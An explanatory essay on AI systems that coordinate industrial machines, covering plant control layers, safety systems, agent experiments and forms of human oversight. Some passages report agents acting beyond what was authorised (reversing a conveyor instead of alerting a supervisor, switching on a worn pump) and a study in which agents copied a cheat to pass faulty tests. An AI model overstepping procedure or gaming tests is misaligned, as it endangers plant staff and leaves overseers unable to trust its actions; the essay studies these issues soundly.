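# AI systems that coordinate other machines in industry: human oversight, loss of skill and accountability

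## How an automated plant is run, and by whom

A coordinating system is an AI system that chooses sub-tasks, assigns them to other automated systems and revises the assignments as results come in. In industry, these systems may be robots, machine tools, vehicles or the controllers that open and close valves. The coordinating system decides which machine does what, in which order, and what happens when one breaks down. A shift team or an engineer used to make these decisions. Few plants run this way so far. Most of the evidence on human oversight, loss of skill and accountability comes from experiments, older industrial automation and other occupations, and it applies to coordinating AI only by analogy.

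Automatic control is old, and a coordinating system is usually added to a plant that already has several layers of it. These layers can be seen in a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Heat at the bottom drives the lighter components up as vapour, and the heavier ones collect below as liquid. ENEOS Materials uses distillation at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-equipment maker Yokogawa. The process runs continuously, so a change in the weather or the feed can affect product quality and energy use.

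### One column, level by level

Engineers commonly describe the equipment around such a column with the Purdue model, a 1990s scheme that sorts a plant's devices and software by their distance from the physical process. The version of the model in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, runs from Level 0 to Level 5.

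Level 0 is the hardware that measures and acts on the process. On the column, it consists of sensors for liquid level, temperature, pressure and flow, and actuators such as pumps and the valves on the feed, steam and outlet lines.

Level 1 holds the local controllers. Many are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run the same program over and over. A controller, a sensor and an actuator together form a control loop. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the steps in its 2023 guide to operational technology, the industry's name for computing that acts on physical equipment. The sensor sends a measurement, the controller compares it with a target (the set point) and calculates a correction, and the actuator carries the correction out. The usual calculation is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

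u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

Here e is the gap between measurement and set point, u is the signal to the valve, and an engineer tunes the three K values. Suppose the liquid stands at 54% of the gauge and the set point is 50%. The first term opens the outlet valve in proportion to the gap. If the level stays high, the second term keeps growing until the valve has opened far enough. The third term damps the movement when the level changes fast. Loops can also be nested. For example, a temperature controller can calculate the set point for a steam-flow controller beneath it.

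The control room is at Level 2. In a refinery or chemical works, it usually has a distributed control system (DCS), which sends set points to the controllers across one site, collects their data and shows the process to operators on screens. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) does a similar job for equipment spread over long distances, such as pipelines and power grids, where a control centre may poll each remote site every few seconds or once a minute. For factories that make separate parts, NIST describes a supervisor for each manufacturing cell, placed above one controller for the machine tool and another for the robot that handles the stock. Machines have long controlled other machines in these ways, under a division of work that engineers fixed beforehand.

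Advanced process control (APC) is software that sits above the basic loops and continuously adjusts many of their targets to keep a process near its best operating point. A single loop handles one variable, but the variables in a column interact. For example, more steam may improve the bottom product while raising the pressure and spoiling the top one. The common form of APC therefore contains a mathematical model of those interactions. In each cycle, it predicts how the column will respond over the coming minutes or hours and finds the combination of moves with the best result within the permitted limits. It sends out only the first of those moves as new targets, then measures again. Companies typically add APC for economic reasons after a plant is running. If an operator switches it off, the basic loops keep holding their current targets.

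Level 3 works on a longer time scale, of hours and shifts. Production management software schedules what the column will make and when it will stop for maintenance, and a database called the historian stores past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business systems, which handle customer orders, stocks and delivery dates.

NIST advises companies to allow network connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a business computer at Level 4 cannot reach devices at Levels 2, 1 or 0 directly. The rule is meant for security, but it also affects where plants can use AI. According to CISA, plants typically use predictive models at Levels 0 to 3, to detect early signs of equipment trouble or advise operators. They typically use large language models, which generate text in response to text, at Levels 4 and 5, perhaps with data exported from lower levels. A coordinating system that read the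 order book and also commanded machines would have to cross a boundary where plants deliberately restrict connections.

### Why the emergency stop is separate

Preventing a disaster is the job of the safety instrumented system, which is separate from the layers described so far. It brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed, regardless of the other controls' commands. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. On a column, one of its functions might be to close the feed valve when the liquid passes a fixed height. The system does not optimise the process, and it may go years without having to act.

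Part of the case for keeping the safety system separate from the ordinary control system is arithmetic. *Control systems*, guidance for major-hazard sites from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the figures. It is old, written when parts of the international safety standard IEC 61508 were still in draft, but its reasoning still holds. Under the guidance, a company may not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. If an operator must then respond to an alarm, HSE typically assumes that the operator fails to act correctly one time in ten, or one time in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. At the typical rate, the dangerous event happens about once in 114 years. Adding an automatic trip that fails one time in a hundred lengthens the interval to about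 11,400 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one level gauge feeds the controller, the alarm and the trip, a single stuck gauge makes all three fail, and the interval drops back towards 11 years. HSE therefore looks for shared power supplies, cable routes and maintenance procedures. Faults can also go unnoticed while a system is idle, so technicians must test it at set intervals.

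Safety systems traditionally had no link to the rest of a plant's controls, but NIST notes that some modern products combine the two so that safety data can reach the control system. The safety part must still meet the relevant standard, IEC 61511.

On 23 March 2005, a distillation tower overflowed at BP's Texas City refinery, in an accident that involved no AI. According to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the crew was restarting the tower after maintenance and pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours while the outlet valve stayed closed. The level indicator showed the liquid falling when the tower was overfilled. A second, redundant high-level alarm did not sound, and the tower had no automatic safety device to stop the feed. Liquid spilled into the overhead pipe and the pressure relief valves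 opened. A disposal stack of an antiquated design, with no flare to burn off the discharge, released the liquid into the open air, where the vapour ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180, according to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. In the terms of HSE's calculation, the tower had an instrument, an alarm and a crew that relied on both, but no independent protection.

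### Who does what

Operators run the process during a shift. *Chemical Plant & System Operators*, a US careers page from My Next Move, says they watch instruments, listen for warning signals, adjust control settings and draw samples for quality tests. Large sites divide this work between field operators and console operators. According to *The Evolution of the Process Control Engineer* (Nimmo, 2008), field operators start equipment by hand, turn large valves and inspect machinery, while console operators work in the control room and may each run several units. By then, many companies had moved the console well away from the process. This protected console operators from explosions, but they lost face-to-face contact with colleagues who could hear or smell that something was wrong.

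Accounts differ on who may stop the plant. Nimmo, a consultant on human factors in control rooms, gave the console operator sole responsibility for abnormal situations, including the decision to shut down. West Virginia University's *Chemical Plant and System Operators* describes operators shutting down equipment in emergencies "as directed by supervisory personnel". Neither is a survey of practice, and sites probably vary. Who has this authority matters more when software issues the orders, because an operator who needs a supervisor's permission has less time left to stop the plant.

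Control engineers design, configure, test and change the control systems. They tune the loops, set the alarm limits and write the interlocks, the logic that blocks dangerous commands. Their choices determine much of what an operator can see and do at the console. Maintenance staff calibrate sensors, repair valves and test the safety functions, but their findings help only if somebody acts on them. At Texas City, CSB found that the unit started up despite earlier reports that the level indicator, the sight glass and a pressure control valve were faulty.

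Some of the people who influence how a plant runs do not work for its owner. Equipment vendors decide what their controllers and software can do and when to issue updates. CISA reports that vendors increasingly build AI into their devices, and that some of it needs an internet connection. System integrators are contractors who combine products from several vendors into one installation and often write the programs that link them.

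Managers decide how many people are on shift and how well the company trains them. BP had cut the central training staff at Texas City from 28 to eight. It had also left the console operator without the extra colleague that a staffing assessment recommended for every startup of that unit.

### A learned controller and an AI agent

Conventional control had not fully automated one purification tower at Yokkaichi. Control Global reports that operators were still adjusting two valves on the tower about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS and Yokogawa gave the job to a program trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and shifts towards actions that score well.

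The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the program on it. For the next six months, operators reviewed the program's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted into the distributed control system by hand. The program then took direct control within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the program off.

In January and February 2022 the learning system ran the tower for 840 hours without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS announced its official adoption after a field test of almost a year, and it has been in service for more than four years. Steam use over the test year was about 40% lower than under manual control. These results come from the customer and the supplier, and the later ones were presented in a talk at the supplier's conference. Even so, four years of routine production is a serious record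 for a learning system in direct control of a process, which HSE once classed as novel.

The Yokkaichi program reads measurements and sets two valves. Its task never changes and it gives no work to other machines, so it is not a coordinating system. AI agents come closer to being one. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by repeatedly observing, choosing an action and calling tools. The model is often a large language model, which produces only text, so the agent needs a way to turn that text into action.

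A tool is ordinary software with a name, a short description and a list of the inputs it needs. One tool might fetch readings from the historian, another might open a maintenance order, and a third might change a set point. Suppose an engineer asks an agent why the column used more steam last night. The program surrounding the model passes it the question and the list of tools. The model replies with a request in a fixed format, naming the historian tool and giving "steam flow, 22:00 to 06:00" as the input. The program checks the request, runs the tool and adds the readings to the model's input. The model may then request the maintenance records, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

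What an agent can do to a plant depends on its tools and their permissions. An agent with read-only tools can only read and analyse data. If an engineer adds a tool that changes set points, a mistaken line of text can move a steam valve. The agent becomes a coordinating system when it also has tools that hand jobs to robots or other agents, and the model decides which of them gets each job. Such a system behaves less predictably than the layers beneath it. A PLC with the same program, stored values and inputs produces the same output, but developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA points out, so identical inputs can lead to different replies.

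### Three separate questions

To oversee such a system, people have to notice when it is wrong and be able to step in soon enough. This depends heavily on the information they have. The Texas City crew could have stopped the feed at any time during those three hours, but the instruments showed a false level, and the display gave too little warning that far more liquid was entering the tower than leaving it.

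Between them, the operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust two valves every 15 minutes, or nearly a hundred times a day. Now that the program controls the valves, they no longer get that practice. An operator might spot a fault at once on a clear display and still handle the valves badly. NIST recommends that plants be able to fall back from full automation to partly manual and then wholly manual operation, which works only if someone on shift can still do the manual work.

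If an agent sends the column a wrong set point and someone is hurt, responsibility could fall on the operator who left the agent running, the engineer who gave it that tool, the integrator who connected it, the vendor, the developer of the model or the managers who set the staffing, among others. CISA tells plant owners to define these roles with their suppliers in advance. Good oversight and well-practised operators would make such an accident less likely, but they would not determine who has to explain it and bear the cost.

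## What it means for an AI system to coordinate machines

In an ordinary plant, engineers decide beforehand which machine controls which, whereas in a coordinating system, the AI decides this itself and changes it while the plant is running.

Whether an AI system coordinates machines depends on who chooses the sub-tasks and who assigns them to particular machines. A company can decide separately whether the system may send commands to equipment, which determines how directly the system's mistakes can affect the plant. For example, a company might let an AI agent plan a whole day's production but not let it start any motors.

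| System | Who chooses the sub-tasks | Who assigns them | Who may send commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant that drafts controller code | Engineer | Engineer | The controller, once an engineer has loaded the program |
| Advanced process control | Engineer, in advance | Engineer, in advance | The software, within set limits |
| Fixed production scheduler | Engineer, in advance | The software, by an engineer's rules | The software or a person, depending on the plant |
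| Agent that only recommends | The AI proposes, a person decides | A person | A person |
| Agent that plans and sends commands | The AI | The AI | The AI, within its permissions |

An engineer might ask an AI assistant for a PLC program that starts three pumps in turn. The assistant may well propose the order, but the engineer reviews, tests and loads the program, and the PLC runs it without the assistant. A bad draft can still cause an accident if the engineer misses the error. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) proposes a borderline case. AI agents would work out a complete production sequence in a simulator, an engineer would approve it, and the factory would run it as a fixed program. The AI would have chosen and assigned every sub-task, but only in advance. If a machine broke down, no AI would revise the plan, so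 no AI system would be coordinating the factory while it ran.

Advanced process control passes the command test because it sends out new targets without human approval, but it fails the other two. Engineers chose the controllers, the limits and the goal, and the software only calculates the best numbers within those settings. It cannot shift a failed pump's work to another pump unless someone has designed the controls to do so.

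Among conventional systems, a fixed production scheduler comes closest to an AI system that coordinates machines. It assigns jobs to machines and may reassign them when one stops, but people listed the operations each product needs and wrote the rules for assigning them. According to Köhle and colleagues, such schedulers are reliable for fixed sequences, but engineers have to anticipate and program every condition from which the plant should recover. For example, a rule to use mill 3 whenever mill 2 stops doesn't help if mill 2 reports finishing a part it never machined.

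An agent that only recommends does not meet the definition if a person issues the assignments, even when the agent works out the whole plan, down to which robot should carry which part. The technical step from advice to command can be small, as the switch to direct control at Yokkaichi showed.

A coordinating system with direct command divides up and assigns work as well as sending commands. The Yokkaichi program sends commands but doesn't coordinate anything. A coordinating system's permissions can vary by tool. An agent might be free to move a conveyor but need an operator's approval to heat an oven, so the third test must be applied to each tool separately.

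*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Stuttgart (Xia, 2026), reviews attempts to spread such decisions among machines before language models existed. One approach gave each production module some autonomy, but communication between modules was so complex that few factories adopted it. Later software agents mostly followed if-then rules, so they could handle only situations a programmer had thought of. A language model can read a description of a new situation and produce a plan that nobody wrote beforehand, although the plan may be wrong.

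### From an order to a machine command

Xia built agents of this kind for a laboratory production plant and described them in papers from 2023 to 2025, which the dissertation reprints. The plant has separate modules for storage, transport, painting, inspection and machining. A digital twin sits between the agents and the machines. It is a software representation of the plant that describes each module and offers the module's functions as services that other software can call.

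In one example, a customer returns a wooden nameplate to have a logo painted on the back. A manager agent receives the order as ordinary text in a prompt that also contains a description of its role, a list of the modules and their skills, some rules and a few worked examples. One rule is that every process begins and ends in storage, and another requires a transport step whenever the work moves between modules. The manager agent replies with seven steps: fetch the nameplate from storage, carry it to the painting module, print the logo, carry it to inspection, check it, carry it back and store it.

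Each step then goes to an operator agent, Xia's term for a piece of software (not a human operator) that handles one module. The agent for the transport robot receives the instruction to take the workpiece from storage to painting and breaks it down further: drive to the storage module and dock, load the workpiece, undock, drive to the painting module and dock, unload. It writes the network address of the matching function beside each action. A conventional program extracts the addresses from the text and calls them in order, and the robot starts moving.

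In the printed example, the robot's description lists four modules that it can travel between. The operator agent still planned the trip to storage, which is not one of them. Xia shortened the prompts for publication, so this may be an editing error, but the agent had been given the restriction and did not flag the conflict.

Xia had an OpenAI model of the time produce 50 plans. Of these, 96% could run without an error and 88% would have made the right product, but only 6% took the fewest possible steps. The original paper describes the 50 as repeated samples from the nameplate example, but the dissertation's summary calls them 50 different tasks. If the paper's description is correct, the results cover only that one example.

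This early version planned everything at the start and received no updates on the work. It chose and assigned sub-tasks but could not revise them, so it met only part of the definition. Xia's later version adds an event log. A program called the data observer monitors the plant's signals and writes each relevant change as a timestamped sentence, worded differently for different readers. Depending on the level of the plant, a bit flipping from 0 to 1 can mean that a motor is on, a workpiece has started to move or a logistics task has begun.

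Suppose the manager agent posts a task to retrieve a white plastic cylinder. A sensor then detects a carrier at the start of conveyor C1, and the observer adds a line to the log. The operator agent for the storage station reads the new lines and its standard operating procedure, under which it must take arriving carriers to the pick-up point. It outputs a brief reason and a command, `conveyor_1_run('forward', 13)`. Another program translates this into an instruction for the plant's controllers, and the belt runs forward for 13 seconds. A new line in the log records that the belt has started, and the agent reads it and decides what to do next. It looks up the cylinder in the inventory, finds it on shelf A_13 and sends the robot arm there.

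To test the commands, Xia collected 100 situations, about two-thirds of them routine, and compared the models' answers with reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the right command in every routine case but in only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and sensor failures. In one failed case, a conveyor would not move forward. The correct response was to alert a supervisor, but the model ordered the belt to reverse for two seconds in case something had jammed. An experienced technician might have tried the same thing, but the procedure required a person to make that decision.

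After further training on examples from the plant, GPT-4o scored 100% in both categories. Xia describes using the same dataset for training and testing, so the score may partly reflect memorised answers. People watched the laboratory plant throughout the experiments. Xia recommends treating such systems as assistants under human supervision and leaving simple, repetitive jobs to ordinary PLC programs.

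### Three ways to arrange the agents

A manager above a row of operators is one possible arrangement among several. Köhle and colleagues, at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, compared three arrangements in a simulation published in October 2026. They modelled it on a small demonstration factory with six modules around a hexagonal conveyor. One module dispenses empty plates, two insert wooden blocks, one inspects the product, one removes the blocks from rejects and one transfers finished products to a delivery vehicle. A typical order is for a plate with five blocks of specified types.

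In the orchestrator design, a central agent runs the conveyor and delegates work to six specialist agents, one for each module. The peer-to-peer design has no central agent. Each of the six module agents moves plates along its own edge of the conveyor and messages the next agent when a plate is on its way. The third design, which the team calls monolithic, is a single agent with the tools for every module.

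All three connect to the factory in the same way. A small server turns each tool request into a call over OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging data and commands with industrial equipment. Before each request to the language model, software adds a snapshot of the factory, including the position of every plate and the latest inspection results. It also hides any tool that could not physically work at that moment. For example, an agent cannot request an inspection before the plate is inside the inspection module.

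The team set nine challenges and ran each design ten times on each challenge, for a total of 270 runs. Every run used Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized language model with open weights, which anyone can download. The model ran on a single workstation. The table gives the share of runs in which the agents fulfilled the order.

| Challenge | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Five identical blocks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
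| 2. Five different blocks from one assembly module | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3. Blocks from both assembly modules, one rotated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4. As 3, with an empty magazine that a person must refill | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5. As 3, with a defective block on the first attempt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6. Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 7. Every block in the first assembly module defective | 20% | 90% | 100% |
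| 8. First assembly module reports success but inserts nothing | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 9. One conveyor segment reports success but moves nothing | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Mean | 87% | 93% | 93% |

Nearly all of the difference between the designs comes from the last three challenges, where the orchestrator fulfilled 63% of the orders and each of the other designs fulfilled 80%. These faults triggered no alarm and the instructions contained no procedure for them, so the agents had to notice that something was wrong and find a way around it.

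In the ninth challenge, the conveyor reported that it had moved a plate clockwise, but the plate stayed where it was. The orchestrator design's central agent could see the whole belt and had little to do except route plates. In all ten runs, it worked out that the clockwise path was blocked and sent the plate the other way. The single agent could also see the whole belt, but it was handling assembly, inspection, recycling and delivery in the same stream of text. Contradictory reports led it to keep retrying the same move, and it did not finish in six of ten runs. The peer-to-peer agents each knew only their own part of the factory. They had to tell one another in messages that a segment was dead, and none of them was responsible for planning a new route for everyone. Köhle and colleagues add that a factory built around one central conveyor inherently puts the peer-to-peer design at a disadvantage.

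In the seventh challenge, the first assembly module held only bad blocks, while the second held good blocks of the same types. The single agent switched to the second module in every run. In one reasoning trace it wrote, "maybe I should try the other assembly module". The orchestrator's central agent usually went back and forth between the assembly agent and the inspection agent without considering the second module. These runs lasted 17 minutes on average before they timed out. With good blocks, the orchestrator completed the same order in 70 seconds.

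Köhle and colleagues do not fully explain why the central agent did not break out of the loop. A plausible reason is that the design divided information between agents. The central agent's instructions specified which module handled each type of block and where to send a plate after an inspection, so it had a rule for each individual failure. The assembly specialist had information only about its own module and could not see an alternative. Only the central agent could see the pattern of repeated failures, and it was following the routing rules. In the single-agent design, one agent had information about the stock of both modules and every failed inspection.

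The single agent also did worse when the team removed the snapshot of the factory. Its mean success rate fell from 93% to 88%, and its successes on the conveyor fault fell from four runs in ten to two. Without the snapshot, it could not tell a broken machine from a mistake in its own record of events. An accurate snapshot is easy to provide in a simulation, but a real line would have to assemble one from sensors, which can be wrong. At Texas City, the level indicator gave a false reading when the crew depended on it.

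With ten runs per challenge, the gap between 50% and 40% is one run, and the overall gap between the orchestrator and the others is six runs in 90. The ranking of the designs could easily change with another factory layout or a stronger model. The explanations for the failures are more useful than the averages. An agent with a narrow job can reason well about that job but miss a cause outside it, while a single agent running the whole factory can see every cause but may lose track of them.

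The experiment also complicates the first of the three tests. Engineers had written the factory's layout, the decision rules and much of the workflow into the agents' instructions, so on routine orders the agents largely followed a route that people had set. Their own choices became important once something broke. An operator could watch weeks of normal production and see little that a conventional scheduler would not have done. The second test has no single answer in the peer-to-peer design either, because assignments emerge from a chain of handovers. This also makes it harder to trace which agent caused a failure.

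In these runs, the false reports of success came from machines, but agents can produce them too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave teams of agents programming problems with a faulty test. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated to pass the test, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The tasks did not involve industrial plants, and one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat.

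### Agents that respond to process faults

A chemical reactor keeps heating up while software computes its next step, whereas a plate of wooden blocks stays as it is. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested agents for fault-tolerant control, which means keeping a process safe and running despite a fault.

One system divides an operator's work into stages. Conventional monitoring software detects the fault. A planning agent then chooses the operating state the plant should move to, and an action agent turns that choice into commands for valves and pumps or new set points for the controllers. Both agents use language models. Conventional software tests the commands and set points in a simulation and checks them against the plant's limits and interlocks. If they fail, it sends the reasons back for another attempt. When the attempts run out, a fallback takes over.

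Both agents draw on a knowledge graph, a database that records how the parts of the plant are related. It shows, for instance, which pump serves which tank and which operating states can follow one another. The planning agent therefore chooses among moves that engineers have already described. It has less freedom than the manager agent in Stuttgart, but it still decides what to do next, and the action agent decides which equipment to use.

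The team simulated two processes and ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models. The first process was a mixing unit with four tanks, whose valves and pumps are either on or off. GPT-4.1-mini recovered from all five kinds of fault in every run, and the older GPT-4o-mini recovered in 41 of 50 runs. (The paper's totals are 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60, which probably include ten fault-free runs for each model.) The second process was a stirred reactor under PID control, where the agents had to find suitable set points for temperature, liquid level and feed. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Runs that ended in the fallback counted as failures, even if the plant kept operating.

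On the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini never left out a valve or pump that the recovery required, but it sometimes added one. When the main pump was wearing out, the planning agent chose a suitable state, but the action agent also switched on the worn pump. Vyas and colleagues suggest that weaker models add common-sense reasoning that conflicts with the plant's formal specification. The reversed conveyor in Stuttgart was a similar error, since in both cases the agent did something that sounded sensible but that nobody had authorised. When a sensor failed, the planning agent made the mistake instead. It often chose a bypass although the normal route was still usable, and the action agent carried out the plan correctly.

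One of the reactor faults was fouling, a build-up of deposits that makes cooling less effective. The temperature controller kept opening the cooling valve until it reached its limit, but the reactor still grew hotter. The action agent then lowered the feed. This reduced the heat from the reaction and made the reactor stable again, but it also reduced output. A human operator might have called a supervisor before giving up output for safety, but here the agent made that decision and software approved it.

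Another fault left the cooling valve stuck almost shut. GPT-4.1-mini found acceptable set points in all ten runs, usually after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini found them in four, all on its first attempt. Corrections did not help in the other six, which suggests that telling a model its answer has failed is of little use if the model cannot work out why.

GPT-4.1-mini's runs took an average of 33 seconds for the mixing unit and 52 for the reactor. That is fast enough for many tanks and batch processes, but far too slow for equipment that needs a response within milliseconds. The experiment also gave the agents an important advantage by assuming that the monitoring software had already identified the fault and its location. In the Siemens simulation, finding the fault was the hard part, so the two studies' success rates are not comparable. The simulation can also test a response only against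 faults that someone has modelled. All the results come from simulated plants.

### What plants use in late 2026

AI agents in industry mostly make recommendations. TechTarget, a technology publisher, describes them as helping to decide what needs attention, which technician to send and which spare part the job requires. Its article emphasizes coordinating the work around the machines, and reports that even this is in production use in few places. Companies find it hard to verify that an agent will behave reliably, so people continue to check its output.

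*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an overview from October, reaches a similar judgement, that industrial uses "remain at an early stage" and often follow workflows that people have defined beforehand. The obstacles it lists include random variation in the models' output, conflicts between agents with different data or goals, and early errors that spread into later steps. The overview also sorts industrial agents into five levels, from assistants that look things up to systems that improve themselves. These levels rank what an agent can accomplish, not what it is allowed to control. An agent that can diagnose faults across a whole factory would rank high even if it had no access to any valves, but a much simpler agent with permission to change set points could do more damage.

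Older equipment is another obstacle. Xia had to retrofit the Stuttgart plant before agents could control it, and some functions required the equipment maker's own software. The agents also needed an accurate description of every module, and many industrial sites have no such descriptions.

Suppliers are nevertheless offering products that would meet all three tests. In November, NVIDIA (2026) described its Factory Operations Blueprint, a reference design that developers can adapt to build a "factory manager agent". In its main example, an inspection machine on a circuit-board line flags a defect, and the manager agent divides the work among three specialist agents. One takes a second look at the defect, another arranges for a robot to carry the board to the repair station, and a third searches for the cause and writes a report.

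However, the blueprint was still in early access, and NVIDIA demonstrated the robot-fleet agent in a simulator. Developers who adopt the design define which decisions an operator must review. Two factories with the same software could therefore get different results on the third test, and changing the settings could switch either factory's system from recommending actions to issuing direct commands.

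NVIDIA also gives the example of a real factory, the Siemens electronics works in Erlangen, Germany, which makes more than a thousand products a year. When a rush order arrives, agents built with the blueprint and used for planning run simulations that account for costs, existing orders, supplies and the set-up of the lines. Previously, a planner had to query each system by hand. NVIDIA, the supplier, says the system could cut costs by up to 20%, but this is not a measured result.

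Most documented cases of language-model agents directly commanding physical equipment come from research. The Stuttgart plant is one case. Köhle and colleagues cite another, by Zhao and colleagues, in which each machine on a physical shop floor had its own agent and the agents negotiated in ordinary language over which machine should take a job. Methods for testing such agents are still under discussion. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports that a forum at an industry conference in Beijing in early December discussed how industrial agents work together and how to test their reliability.

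None of these sources documents a factory in routine production where an AI agent chooses the sub-tasks, assigns them and commands the machines without a person's approval. Such factories may already exist, since the sources do not cover every factory.

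## How the work of operators and engineers changes

No factory of this kind has been documented, so the best guide to its staff's work is research on people who run older automatic systems. Engineers call this work supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and intervenes, but doesn't steer it moment by moment. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compares this person to a manager who gives staff general directions. The staff turn the directions into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager.

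The supervisor's work can be divided into five steps. Planning means deciding what the computer should do, including any sub-goals, and when it should stop. Instructing means programming those plans into the computer. Monitoring means watching normal operation and adjusting set points while automatic control continues. Intervening means interrupting automatic control, for instance in an emergency or to let a technician make a repair. Learning means using the experience to plan better.

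On a distillation column, an operator might plan a change of product, enter the new targets, watch the temperatures settle and take over a valve that sticks. Next time, the operator might start the change an hour earlier. Monitoring and small adjustments alternate quickly, while lessons affect plans only over long periods. Sheridan's *Automation* lists diagnosing a problem as a separate step before intervening. With a coordinating system, that step could take a while, because the operator first has to find out what goal the system was pursuing.

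Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that supervisory control could never become a completely closed loop, because the human supervisor must be able to set sub-goals. A coordinating system sets most of these sub-goals, leaving the person to decide the overall goal, the priorities and the limits.

### Ten levels and four functions

How much of the work a computer takes over is a matter of degree. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out a scale of ten levels. In the shorter wording that later became standard, it runs roughly as follows:

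1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

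A single number doesn't show which part of the work the computer does, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At Yokkaichi, the software already gathered and analysed the measurements when it only made recommendations. After the switch to direct control, it also chose the actions and carried them out.

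Critics object that a single scale assumes the person loses whatever control the machine gains. The crew at Texas City filled the tower with very little automation and still had no effective control over it, because the level reading was false. An operator with accurate displays and a working stop button could have more control over a highly automated line. The scale also combines how much the machine does with how much the person is told, since Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards.

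The levels may also be poor predictors. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, agree that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions differ from what is observed in practice. They want research to move from constrained, artificial tasks towards the problems that designers of real plants face. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

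A coordinating system can have different permissions for different tools, so a label such as "a Level 6 factory" would mean very little. The levels are still useful for describing a single permission.

### Supervising a system that supervises others

Sheridan and Hennessy already allowed for several layers of computers. In their basic scheme, one computer communicates with the person and directs several simpler ones, each with its own task, and designers can add further layers between them. Sheridan and Hennessy warned that it is hard to see from any one layer what the others are doing. This separation can be efficient in normal operation, but in abnormal operation it can make it very difficult for the supervisor to work out the system's state.

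In the Siemens runs where the orchestrator kept sending a plate back and forth between assembly and inspection, an operator's screen might have read "Order 14: assembly in progress" the whole time. That would have been accurate, but to spot the problem, the operator would have needed to know how often the agent had repeated the two sub-tasks and that a second assembly module was available.

A summary of a coordinating system's work always leaves out detail, and it can also leave out a decision the system made. If a fixed scheduler sends a job to mill 3, an engineer can look up the rule that sent it there. A language-model agent may have no such rule, in which case the engineer has to reconstruct the choice from logs. The same order may also produce a different plan the next day.

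The summary may also come from the system being supervised. Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish an operator's trust in how well a system performs from trust in its reports about its own performance. Most readings on a conventional control screen come from sensors, but an agent's message that a plate has reached inspection may be based on a sensor reading or only on the agent's own earlier command. Sheridan and Hennessy suggest giving operators a choice of displays, some with direct access to the details and others that work through an intelligent intermediary. For a coordinating system, the direct display would need to show raw measurements beside the agent's account, along with the current sub-tasks and the reason for each assignment, though operators might still miss errors.

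### Approval, veto and review

Levels 5, 6 and 7 correspond to three ways of keeping a person involved. Suppose an agent decides to raise the temperature of a paint-curing oven.

| Form of oversight | What the operator does | What happens if the operator is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Agrees before the oven heats up | The oven stays as it is and the work waits |
| Watching with a veto | Has 60 seconds to cancel the command | The oven heats up although nobody has checked |
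| Reviewing afterwards | Reads the record later in the shift | The review comes later, or not at all |

When operators have 60 seconds to veto an action, the system goes ahead if they don't respond. An operator who is too busy to respond in time can in effect only review the action afterwards, and this probably happens just when things are going wrong. Reviewing afterwards makes sense for actions that someone can undo, such as sending a robot to the wrong shelf, but it offers little protection against permanent damage such as scorched paint.

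Prior approval is the strictest of the three, but it takes time. If an agent issues 200 commands in an eight-hour shift and each approval takes a minute, approvals fill more than 40% of the shift. A company could instead ask the operator to approve whole plans. One approval would have covered all seven steps for the nameplate in Stuttgart, for example. But a coordinating system revises its plans, so somebody has to define which revisions need a new approval. Skipping an inspection should require one, but changing the robot that carries a part might not.

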